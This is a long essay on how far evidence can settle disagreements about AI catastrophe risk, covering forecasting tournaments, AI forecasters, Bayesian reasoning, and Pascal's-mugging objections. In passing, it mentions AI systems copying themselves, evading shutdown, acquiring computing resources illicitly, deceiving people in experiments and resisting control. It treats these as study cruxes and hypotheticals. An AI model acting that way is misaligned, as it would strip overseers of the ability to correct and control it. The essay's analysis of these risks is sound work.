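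The tournament used a version of reciprocal scoring, but the results are hard to interpret. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting others' answers put the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors may understand their opponents' arguments best. Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, and most participants gave low figures. Someone who said 1% and expected similar answers from everyone would score well without understanding any argument, while someone who said 32% and made the same assumption would score badly.

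In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose using the method to judge which explanations are insightful and which policies would reduce risk most. They argue that it could save many lives even if it improves forecasts only one to five years ahead. This is more modest than claiming that the method can find the right P(doom) for 2100, and shorter-range questions would sometimes let researchers check for shared bias.

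### AI systems that forecast

AI systems can now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, includes questions from prediction markets and questions about statistics such as share prices. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often concern one-off events and need more judgement. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolating from older questions.

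The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, too little to rule out chance. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points, so adding the weaker bots made the team much worse.

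De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks forecasting bots succeed mainly by being thorough. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that makes one of these bots. He describes its agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question, and says AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. He had doubted that AI could match people's practical judgement, but now thinks people often use judgement because they lack time for the analysis. On questions about AI catastrophe, however, even a fast researcher has few past cases to look up.

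### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began applying these abilities to catastrophic risk. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The published figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

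The launch figures date from 10 September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| Probability of a catastrophe | Caused by AI | From any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

In October, Harford quoted a figure of under 5% for 2050, which is lower than the figure at launch, perhaps because the forecasts change from week to week. Both figures are much higher than the expert panel's 2%. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The models were trained on much of the same text, so this fivefold range suggests that the median depends considerably on which four models lead the index.

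AIRO also makes conditional forecasts. The models' median forecast was that the leading score on Epoch AI's index would be 176 in March 2027. The institute then asked each model to assume a higher score, which that model had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded. With this faster progress over the next six months, the ensemble's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, but only from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

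Testing AIRO's main forecasts would take a very long time. About 700 independent forecasts of 0.47% would have to pass without a catastrophe before the results favoured a figure ten times lower by 20 to 1. The project's forecasts of smaller harms are easier to test. They cover cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and incidents with misaligned AI at several levels of severity, one of which is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones, which we can observe.

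Extrapolating from AI incidents to existential catastrophe resembles the way astronomers extrapolate from fireballs to large asteroids, but with a weaker basis. Even the astronomers' extrapolation is wrong by a factor of five for asteroids one kilometre across, and earlier impacts don't affect later ones. A run of AI incidents could be a sign of worse to come, or governments could respond with rules that prevent anything worse. A model that predicts the incidents perfectly might therefore still be wrong about the catastrophe.

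### How far skill extends to unusual questions

The next step is to measure how forecasting skill declines as questions become less like the ones AI systems have forecast well. After conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, Alexander (2026) discusses three kinds of unusual question in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

Conditional questions ask what will happen if something else happens first. AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The researchers believe the systems have improved but remain below the best superforecasters, and they are preparing a better test. AIRO's factor of 1.42 therefore comes from a type of forecast at which AI systems have not yet shown the same skill as on ordinary questions.

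Causal questions are harder still. Forecasters might think the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. That might be because Democrats harm the economy, or because voters turn to them when the economy is already bad. Similarly, a high score on Epoch AI's index might be associated with more risk because capable models are dangerous, or because competition between companies raises both the score and the risk. In the second case, holding back a single model might do little to reduce the risk. Alexander suggests that an AI forecaster could separate such explanations by considering many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast one by one but manageable for an AI.

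The third kind is questions about AI itself. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September. One such surprise proves little, since events with a 5% probability should happen one time in 20. But together with the errors Todd lists, it suggests the AI systems share the human superforecasters' tendency to underestimate AI. Alexander adds that some experts see no problem to explain.

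An estimate of existential catastrophe from AI combines all three difficulties with a time horizon of decades. People currently check AI forecasters on long-range questions mainly by seeing whether their forecasts agree. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two AI systems gave 7% and 8.8% for the same question, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Alexander found this encouraging but acknowledged that he didn't know whether any of the figures was right. Agreement gives some reassurance that no single system made a careless mistake, but, as with reciprocal scoring, it can't reveal a mistake that all of them share.

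The institute has found a way to check causal forecasts using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Alexander explains that researchers can save a game, change one thing and replay it many times to see how much the change matters. The same method could test forecasts of extinction, since researchers can still score the forecasts after a civilisation in the game dies out. They could then measure whether AI systems that predict ordinary events in the game well also predict its rare disasters well. Assuming that the same is true outside the game would be a further step, because the rules there are unknown and nobody can replay the result.

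## Which probability questions evidence can settle

Bayes's rule explains why some disagreements about probability end quickly while others persist for decades. It is easiest to see in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Someone who puts P(doom) at 10% is giving it odds of 1 to 9. If an observation is equally probable whether or not a catastrophe is coming, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 10%, however alarming the observation seems. If it is three times as probable when a catastrophe is coming, the odds become 3 to 9 and the estimate rises to 25%.

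Most news about AI has no obvious likelihood ratio, so people have to work one out from their models of how AI behaves. A draft essay, *The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, imagines Harriet, who is undecided between several models of the world. Suppose she gives a 20% probability to a model in which catastrophe has a 50% chance, and 80% to one in which it can't happen. Her P(doom) is 10%. If an experiment produces a result four times as probable under the dangerous model, the two models become equally likely and her P(doom) rises to 25%. Someone who also began at 10%, but was sure of a single model that gives that figure, would stay at 10% after the same experiment.

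### Two people who see the same evidence

Now take two people who start at 0.1% and 25%, and who agree on the likelihood ratio of everything they see.

| Combined likelihood ratio of the evidence | Person who started at 0.1% | Person who started at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| 1/10 | 0.01% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 25% |
| 10 | 1% | 77% |
| 100 | 9% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.7% |
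| 100,000 | 99% | 99.997% |

The second person's odds are 333 times the first person's in every row, because both multiply their odds by the same number. Alarming evidence at first widens the gap between their estimates from 25 percentage points to 88. Only overwhelming evidence brings them close to agreeing that catastrophe is likely. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 takes about ten independent observations, each twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and even then the first person is only at 50%. Reassuring evidence brings their estimates within a fraction of a percentage point of each other sooner, although one is still hundreds of times the other.

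### The argument that the evidence will never discriminate

A 2026 essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that even this slow convergence will not happen for AI catastrophe. The essayist calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give nearly the same figure from the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical, although nobody has seen one, because telescope observations bear directly on it. The essayist argues that P(doom) is not canonical because the evidence so far fits optimistic and pessimistic theories equally well.

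For example, a year without an AI catastrophe fits both a theory on which AI stays safe and a theory on which AI kills everyone once it becomes capable enough. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the essayist claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not help people decide between the theories.

Years without a catastrophe can be evidence against a pessimistic theory. Suppose the pessimistic theory implies a steady 1% risk each year and the optimistic one implies none. Ten years without a catastrophe have a 90% probability on the pessimistic theory, so observing them would lower a 25% credence in it only to 23%. A thousand such years have a probability of about one in 23,000, so observing them would lower the same 25% credence to 0.0014%. Such years provide no evidence only if the danger has yet to begin. Most pessimists think it hasn't begun, since they worry about systems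 more capable than today's, but years without a catastrophe after such systems arrive should change their minds.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against the claim that estimates based on the historical record are biased because nobody would be here to observe them if humanity had not survived. Some researchers doubt for the same reason that survival can count as evidence, but a simple count supports Thomas. Of 1,000 civilisations that face a 1% yearly risk, about 904 survive ten years, while 1,000 that face no risk all survive, so a survivor is slightly more likely to be one of the safe ones.

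The essayist's next argument is stronger. Suppose a new AI model finds many zero-day exploits, which are ways to attack software through flaws its makers don't know about. One camp raises its estimate of the risk because it sees AI capabilities growing faster than our ability to control them, while the other lowers its estimate because it sees a warning that will push governments to regulate in time. The essayist attributes these reactions to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, but only as an illustration, and notes that Bostrom's recent paper on when to build superintelligence considers risks from 1% to 99% without defending any one figure.

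If people disagree about which way news should move their odds, the gap between those odds sometimes widens and sometimes narrows. As an invented example, suppose two people's odds start out differing by the 333-fold ratio in the table, and each development either halves or doubles that ratio. If every development halved it, they would agree after eight or nine developments. If 60% halved it, agreement would take about 42 developments on average, and if 51% did, about 420. If more than half doubled it, their odds would tend to keep moving further apart.

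The essay also uses algorithmic information theory to explain where starting points come from. In this theory, each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its prior probability. The program's length depends on the programming language, and the essay compares a worldview to a language in which some futures are short to describe and others long. If doom takes ten bits fewer than safety in one language and ten bits more in another, the prior odds differ by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. The length of the programs needed to translate between the languages limits this difference, so the essay does not conclude that any P(doom) is as good as any other. But nobody has written either worldview as a program, so the limit is unknown. The mathematics is mostly a more precise way of saying that people with opposite starting points will keep disagreeing if the evidence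 doesn't favor one view over the other.

### "Permanent" and other words about forever

The essayist also objects to defining the catastrophe as a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because no finite observation can confirm that humanity will never recover. After a thousand years of machine rule, people might still regain control in the following century. Any rule for sorting simulated futures into doomed and not doomed has to stop after a finite time, so it will misclassify some of them. The essayist proves that a more accurate rule needs more information, some of which neither computers nor data can supply, and calls precise percentages for such events "a structural illusion".

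The conclusion is much stronger than the proof supports. The proof establishes only a minimum error, which halves with each bit added to the rule. Ignoring an unspecified constant, the minimum for a 100-bit rule, about as long as a dozen letters of text, is below one in 10³⁰. The actual error could be far larger, but its size depends on how likely humanity is to recover after a very long time, and people can have a credence about that too. The problem largely doesn't apply to extinction, because an outside observer could confirm it in a finite time.

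An ideal reasoner can assign a probability even to the claim that something will happen forever. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) considers a reasoner who weights all computable patterns by their simplicity. As this reasoner sees the sun rise on more mornings, the probability it assigns to the sun rising forever approaches 1. The paper adds that two people with different other information may disagree, with one becoming certain that the sun will always rise and the other that it will eventually fail to, even though both consider failure tomorrow less and less likely.

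Two people can agree ever more closely about tomorrow's risk and still disagree about whether a catastrophe will ever happen. For example, one might put the chance of failure on day *n*, given no earlier failure, at 1/(*n* + 1), and the other at 1/(*n* + 1)². By day 10,000, both estimates are about one in 10,000 or lower. Yet the first implies that failure is certain to happen eventually, while the second implies a one-half probability that it never will. This is a good reason to put a deadline in the question.

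### The alien astronomers

A critic of the essay asked what alien astronomers should think if no meteor had ever hit their planet and they saw one the size of the Moon heading for it. They would have no precedent, but they could use physics to predict what would happen. The critic added that the world already contains vast evidence about algorithms, economics and politics. In the critic's view, an ideal reasoner who considered all of it, and could simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence, should be able to settle the question of AI as well.

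The essayist answered that although the meteor is unprecedented, its mechanism is familiar, because the aliens have studied gravity by watching other objects. With AI, the mechanism itself is in dispute. More data won't help resolve that dispute if both sides' models predict all of it equally well, and unlimited computing power can't make up for data that nobody has.

The answer is right about the meteor, and it explains the difficulty better than complaints about missing precedents do. It is less convincing about AI, because it depends on the rival models predicting the same data. The essayist argues that they do because models are modular, so a person can attach a different ending to any accurate account of the present. But someone who expects catastrophe because they think training gives AI systems dangerous goals, and then learns that it doesn't, can keep the prediction only by giving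 up the reason for it. To investigate whether the two sides do expect the same things, researchers can ask them.

### Looking for a disagreement about the near future

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from two opposing camps tried to find near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. One participant had co-written the *AI 2027* scenario. Another was Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

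Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which members of both camps later wrote together, lists what they agree on. They all thought that AI might match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, that alignment was unsolved, and that the world of early 2029 would probably look much like that of 2025. They also expected that AI would not yet be able to discover new science independently by then, which seems too cautious now that OpenAI has announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The *AI 2027* camp had agreed to this part of the list "only barely", so the announcement presumably favours them, but nobody had written down the probabilities needed to calculate by how much.

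The camps do disagree about something that could happen fairly soon. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop that leads to vastly more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect external obstacles, such as the need for real-world data, to prevent that, but concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens. Both sides therefore agree that such a loop would be evidence against that thesis, though they might still argue about whether one had begun, since AI already does part of the work of AI research.

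Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky had a similar experience in 2021, when they looked for a prediction that would distinguish their views. Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the one they settled on. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky 16%, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI reached that standard, which is evidence for Yudkowsky's view with a likelihood ratio of 2. If none had, the ratio would have favoured Christiano's view by only 1.1. It would take eight or nine results like the actual one, all favouring the same view, to outweigh a 333-fold difference in odds. The two had failed to find a bet on deeper questions, such as whether progress would be smooth or sudden, and Christiano thought this one provided little evidence about them.

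### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The most thorough search was the 22-person project that Karger described in his interview. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, many of whom worked on AI safety. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

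The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. To make "permanent" more precise, the organisers counted either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which world population was below one million or yearly output was below $1 trillion. A takeover that left billions of people alive in a rich world would not count, even if those people had no power.

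The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio of their odds fell from 333 to about 208. Even that fall overstates how far they persuaded each other, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the response of governments and the public to AI, which had grown after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

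The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates. For the most promising ones that would resolve by 2030, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability they would then give to catastrophe. The researchers calculated the corresponding probability of catastrophe after a "no".

| Event by 2030 | Probability: concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's P(doom): if yes, if no | Sceptics' P(doom): if yes, if no | Expected disagreement |
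|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators such as METR find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% | 5.35% smaller |
| Major powers are at war with each other for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.2%, 0.12% | 2.11% smaller |
| The computing power needed for leading performance falls 100-fold within a month | 15%, 2% | 32%, 23.1% | 0.3%, 0.1% | 1.43% smaller |
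| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.1% | 1.64% larger |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%, 5% | 2%, 23.8% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 1.95% larger |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own P(doom) | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 10.33% larger |

All figures are medians, and figures in the same row can come from different people. The last column shows the result for the median pair, each pair being one sceptic and one concerned participant.

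For the first question, that pair was a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, whom the report calls Blake and Yael. If evaluators find these abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake hardly moves, so the gap widens to about 30 percentage points. If they don't, Yael drops to 19.4% and the gap narrows to 19. Weighting each outcome by how likely the pair think it is gives an expected gap about one point smaller than the original 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues get 5.35% because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. The best crux they found would therefore close about a twentieth of the gap on average, mainly because evaluators might not find these abilities.

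A person's present credence must equal the average of the credences they expect to have later, so a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if a single question could greatly reduce a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. But a large gap can depend almost entirely on one near-term question. In an example from the full report, Alice puts extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, yet both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so they would nearly agree once they knew. The collaboration looked for a crux like this and didn't find one.

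The results partly support the essayist. Ten participants said that world economic growth above 15% in any year up to 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, others as a sign that people had managed to control it. AI has since solved important open problems in mathematics, a major advance by the standards of 2023, but the median participants had expected this to lower one group's estimate slightly and raise the other's by only 0.02 percentage points.

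The results also contradict the essayist's claim that both sides predict the same observations. The concerned group thought the evaluators' finding 25 times as likely as the sceptics did. An onlooker who thinks the two groups equally likely to be right would start with a P(doom) of about 13%. Such a finding would raise that estimate to about 24%, and its absence by the end of 2030 would lower it to about 10%. The same evidence is much more informative for an undecided person than for the participants, whom the organisers had picked because they disagreed so strongly.

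Each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1% if the typical superforecaster's estimate reached 5%, but would not change it if alignment researchers changed their minds. The study was small, and many answers took no more than ten minutes. Nobody estimated the combined effect of several surprising events, which might bring the groups closer than the table suggests.

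Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of intellectual work by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or cause widespread misery within the next thousand years, close to the concerned group's 40%. We could learn little about the 25th century from anything observed before 2030.

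### Five tests of whether evidence can help

These cases suggest what makes a probability question tractable, meaning that evidence can bring reasonable people's answers closer together:

1. **A defined event and a deadline.** People have to know what would count and when they would know.
2. **An agreed mechanism.** The alien astronomers can predict an impact they have never seen because they agree about gravity.
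3. **Precursors that rival views predict differently.** The two sides also need to agree beforehand what each result would mean. The essayist's suggested example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of computing resources illicitly and on its own.
4. **Milder versions that people can observe.** Small asteroids tell astronomers something about large ones.
5. **The ability to intervene and see a result.** Changing one thing and watching what follows can separate explanations that fit the same history.

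A question can meet some of these tests for its early steps but not for its last one. Cosmos Institute compares P(doom) with early estimates of the share of people infected with Covid who would die. Researchers could base those estimates on measurements of hospital admissions and the severity of cases. For AI, researchers can measure how often models deceive people in experiments, but there is no accepted way to calculate a probability of extinction from those measurements.

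| Question | Defined event and deadline | Agreed mechanism | Informative precursors | Milder versions | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an asteroid over 1 km wide hit Earth this century? | Yes | Yes | Yes, its orbit | Yes, smaller impacts | Yes, deflection |
| Will an AI disaster kill a million people by 2035? | Yes | In part | Some | Yes, smaller incidents | In part, by testing safeguards |
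| Will AI cause human extinction this century? | Yes | No | A few | In part | Only on early steps |
| Will AI permanently destroy humanity's potential? | No | No | A few | In part | Only on early steps |
| Do we live in a simulation? | Definite claim, no deadline | No | Almost none | Only simulations that we run | No |
| Are you a Boltzmann brain? | Definite claim, no deadline | For how brains form, but not for how to count them | Almost none | Only tiny fluctuations | No |

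The asteroid question passes every test. In 2022 NASA even crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measured the change in the asteroid's orbit. The question of whether an impact would permanently end civilisation would start to fail these tests.

Whether an AI disaster will kill a million people by 2035 is a harder question, but people will learn the answer within a decade. They would still need to decide in advance whether a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot counts as an AI disaster. Researchers can remove a safeguard from a model and see what the model then helps people to do, and smaller incidents will show which routes to harm are real. Such a disaster and extinction share many early steps, so progress on the first question is also some progress on the second. There is least evidence about the steps that only extinction requires, such as those in the later premises of Carlsmith's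 argument.

The probability of a permanent loss of humanity's potential is even harder to settle with evidence, partly because people disagree about what would count as a loss. Forecasters can instead ask something they can check, such as whether elected governments will still control their armed forces in 2100. They will get better evidence on that, but it is a different question, and a person could reasonably give it a very different probability.

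All three AI questions are nonetheless easier to settle with evidence than the question of whether we live in a simulation. Competent simulators could arrange for us to see almost anything, so almost any observation fits the simulation hypothesis. AI developers have no such control over what we see, so observations can contradict a theory about how their systems behave. Anyone alive in 2101 will know that AI did not wipe out humanity in the 21st century, whereas another 75 years of ordinary life would give us almost no evidence about whether we live in a simulation.

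The Boltzmann brain question is also difficult because it is self-locating, meaning that it concerns which observer you are. Even with a list of every observer in the universe, you might not know which one was you. Whether AI causes extinction this century is only a question about what happens, so a complete account of what AI will do in that time would settle it.

As with these stranger questions, people estimating the risk of AI catastrophe fall back on their starting credences where the evidence runs out, and two careful reasoners at 0.1% and 25% may have no further evidence to offer each other. Experiments will become more informative if AI systems approach the point at which pessimists expect them to resist control, because optimists and pessimists will then have to make different predictions about the same systems. But the catastrophe itself could be the first observation that decisively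 favors one theory over the other.

A question that evidence can't settle may still be meaningful. The number of birds alive at noon on 1 January 1500 was either even or odd, though nobody will ever find out which. A sensible credence for "even" is 50%. The sensible credence that the number was exactly ten billion is close to zero, even though nobody will find that out either. Showing that P(doom) is untestable therefore gives no reason to think it is low or high.

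## Acting on a disputed probability, and alternatives to a single number

Governments, companies and researchers have to decide what to do about AI while people still disagree about how dangerous it is. One common method is to compare the expected values of possible actions. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He doesn't know how worried he ought to be, but he has agreed to advise an institute that recruits mathematicians to work on AI safety. If they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

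Safety research that lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves 8.3 million lives in expectation, given a world population of 8.3 billion. Going from 30% to 29.9% saves as many as going from 1% to 0.9%, so people with very different P(doom)s could agree that the research is worth doing. They would still have to agree on how much it lowers the risk. Someone who puts extinction at 0.01% can't think that anything would lower it by 0.1 points. Safety research could also backfire, for example by helping companies build more capable systems sooner. If it has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 45% chance of raising it by as much, the expected saving drops to 830,000 lives.

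### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Gowers's eight million includes only people alive today. Some people also count everyone who might be born if humanity survives. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* warns that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk can then outweigh any ordinary good cause. If the future could contain 10³⁰ people, to invent a figure, lowering the probability of extinction by one in 10²⁰ would save ten billion lives in expectation, more than everyone now alive. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational because the reward is infinite.

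The same trouble arises with finite rewards. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*, and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue, also called *Pascal's mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in ten quadrillion. His expected gain is

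10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days,

which he values more than the wallet, so he hands it over. If he had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that made decisions this way, since tiny differences between tiny probabilities would determine what it did. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, has a mugger use research on existential risk to rob Pascal's descendant.

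One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but this can mean turning down a much larger benefit because it is slightly less likely, as Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In a version of their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten times as long but works only 99.9% of the time, and then keeps offering further swaps on the same terms. Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 of them the person will almost certainly die today, with a chance of about 2 in 10²² of living for an unimaginably long time.

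Anyone who would refuse the whole series must either refuse some swap in it, giving up a tenfold gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of these unattractive features.

Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), concludes that people can set formal decision theory aside when it gives bad results, as they have for most of history. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), would rather act on tiny probabilities, because refusing to can make today's best choice depend on events in ancient Egypt. Schwitzgebel's advice is easier to accept, but people who follow it need some way to tell when the theory's results are bad.

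### The humble cosmologist

An unsupported probability of less than 1% can cause similar trouble. In *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, a journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that we live in a simulation and that its owners will shut it down. Some philosophers take this danger seriously, and Greene has proposed calculating the expected value of physics experiments that might provoke a shutdown. The cosmologist would like to answer "I don't know", but when the journalist insists on numbers, he says that the risk is above 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and spreads his credence evenly over the orders of magnitude. He gives a 1% chance that the risk is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, and so on, up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%.

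His median is 10⁻⁵⁰. But the overall probability of a shutdown is the mean of this distribution,

1/(100 ln 10) ≈ 0.43%,

and the newspaper reports that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of doom. About nine-tenths of that figure comes from the final 1%, in which the risk is above 10%.

The cosmologist is then given access to a device that would permanently remove the risk of a shutdown but has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. By expected value he should use it, since it would reduce the chance of doom by more than three-quarters, but titotal, who wrote the draft under that name, would refuse.

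The journalist's arithmetic is correct, but the cosmologist's numbers are the problem. As one commenter points out, the result depends on his lower limit. The same method would have given 1 in 23 if he had started at 10⁻¹⁰, and 1 in 2,300 if he had started at 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who knows nothing has no reason to prefer any of these limits, so this is another case of the partition problem. The even spread is also less modest than it looks, because it includes a 1% credence that the risk is above one in ten, and he has no evidence for that.

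Another commenter thinks the headline should have said that an expert sees a 1% chance that the danger is high, which is a reason to investigate before acting. If the cosmologist first learned the true risk, and used the device only if that risk was above 1 in 1,000, the overall chance of doom would fall to about 1 in 29,000. In the story, he can't investigate because he has five minutes to decide.

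titotal also applies the paradox to AI. Charlie is 99% sure that the danger from AI is nonsense but gives a 1% credence to the argument that a new American data centre will kill everyone. He has to decide whether to bomb it and risk a nuclear war. The draft says that expected value favours the attack, provided a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction. This doesn't follow if Charlie counts only people alive today. A 1% chance of losing 8.3 billion people is 83 million expected deaths, while a 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people is 100 million. If he also counts 10³⁰ people who might live later, extinction outweighs everything else and the draft is right.

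### When the worry stops applying to AI

According to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, people who work on AI safety put the chance of human extinction within a decade at 10%, 20% or 50%, which are the kind of probabilities everyone deals with in ordinary life. But Pascal's decision depended on the chance that handing over his wallet would make a difference. The corresponding figure for AI is the chance that an action prevents a catastrophe, which can be far smaller than P(doom). Suppose a treaty would halve a 10% risk, and a campaign makes its adoption one percentage point more likely. The campaign then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If 10,000 researchers together lower the risk by one percentage point, they each lower it by one in a million on average.

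*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests one in a million as a cautious threshold, above which nobody should worry that they are falling for Pascal's mugging. Airline passengers are glad that pilots practise for engine failure, even though a given pilot's practice is very unlikely to prevent a crash, since a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours and an airliner can land without it. The essay also shows why a higher threshold would be dangerous. By its rough estimate, crossing a British road once without looking carries an 8 in a million chance of injury. Someone who ignored all risks below one in 100,000 would never look, and if they crossed once a day for 80 years, they would have about a 21% chance of being hurt.

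By this standard, even a low P(doom) can justify work on AI safety. If P(doom) is 0.1%, an action that removes a thousandth of that risk has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

The quality of the estimate is a bigger problem than its size. In a comment on the essay, a reader argues that a one in a trillion chance should be taken at face value if it comes from good models of asteroid orbits. On this view, a probability is Pascalian when someone more or less made it up and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Estimates of AI catastrophe fall between the asteroid model and the mugger's promise, because researchers can test a few of the early steps but none of the last ones.

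An estimate of 10% can be too low by at most a factor of ten. It could be too high by a much larger factor, but being confident of that would require good evidence of safety, which is also scarce. The comparison with Pascal's mugging therefore seems wrong when the argument concerns people alive today and actions with at least a one in a million chance of making a difference. It is much fairer when the argument relies on multiplying 10³⁰ future people by a probability that nobody can support.

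### Whether governments may act on such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor's separate objection concerns the legitimacy of government. A government that restricts its citizens owes them an explanation, whereas someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby does not, because people can ignore the odds. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on openly releasing AI models, which would disadvantage the people and companies who benefit from open models in order to prevent a speculative harm. They don't object to companies or private individuals using the forecasts.

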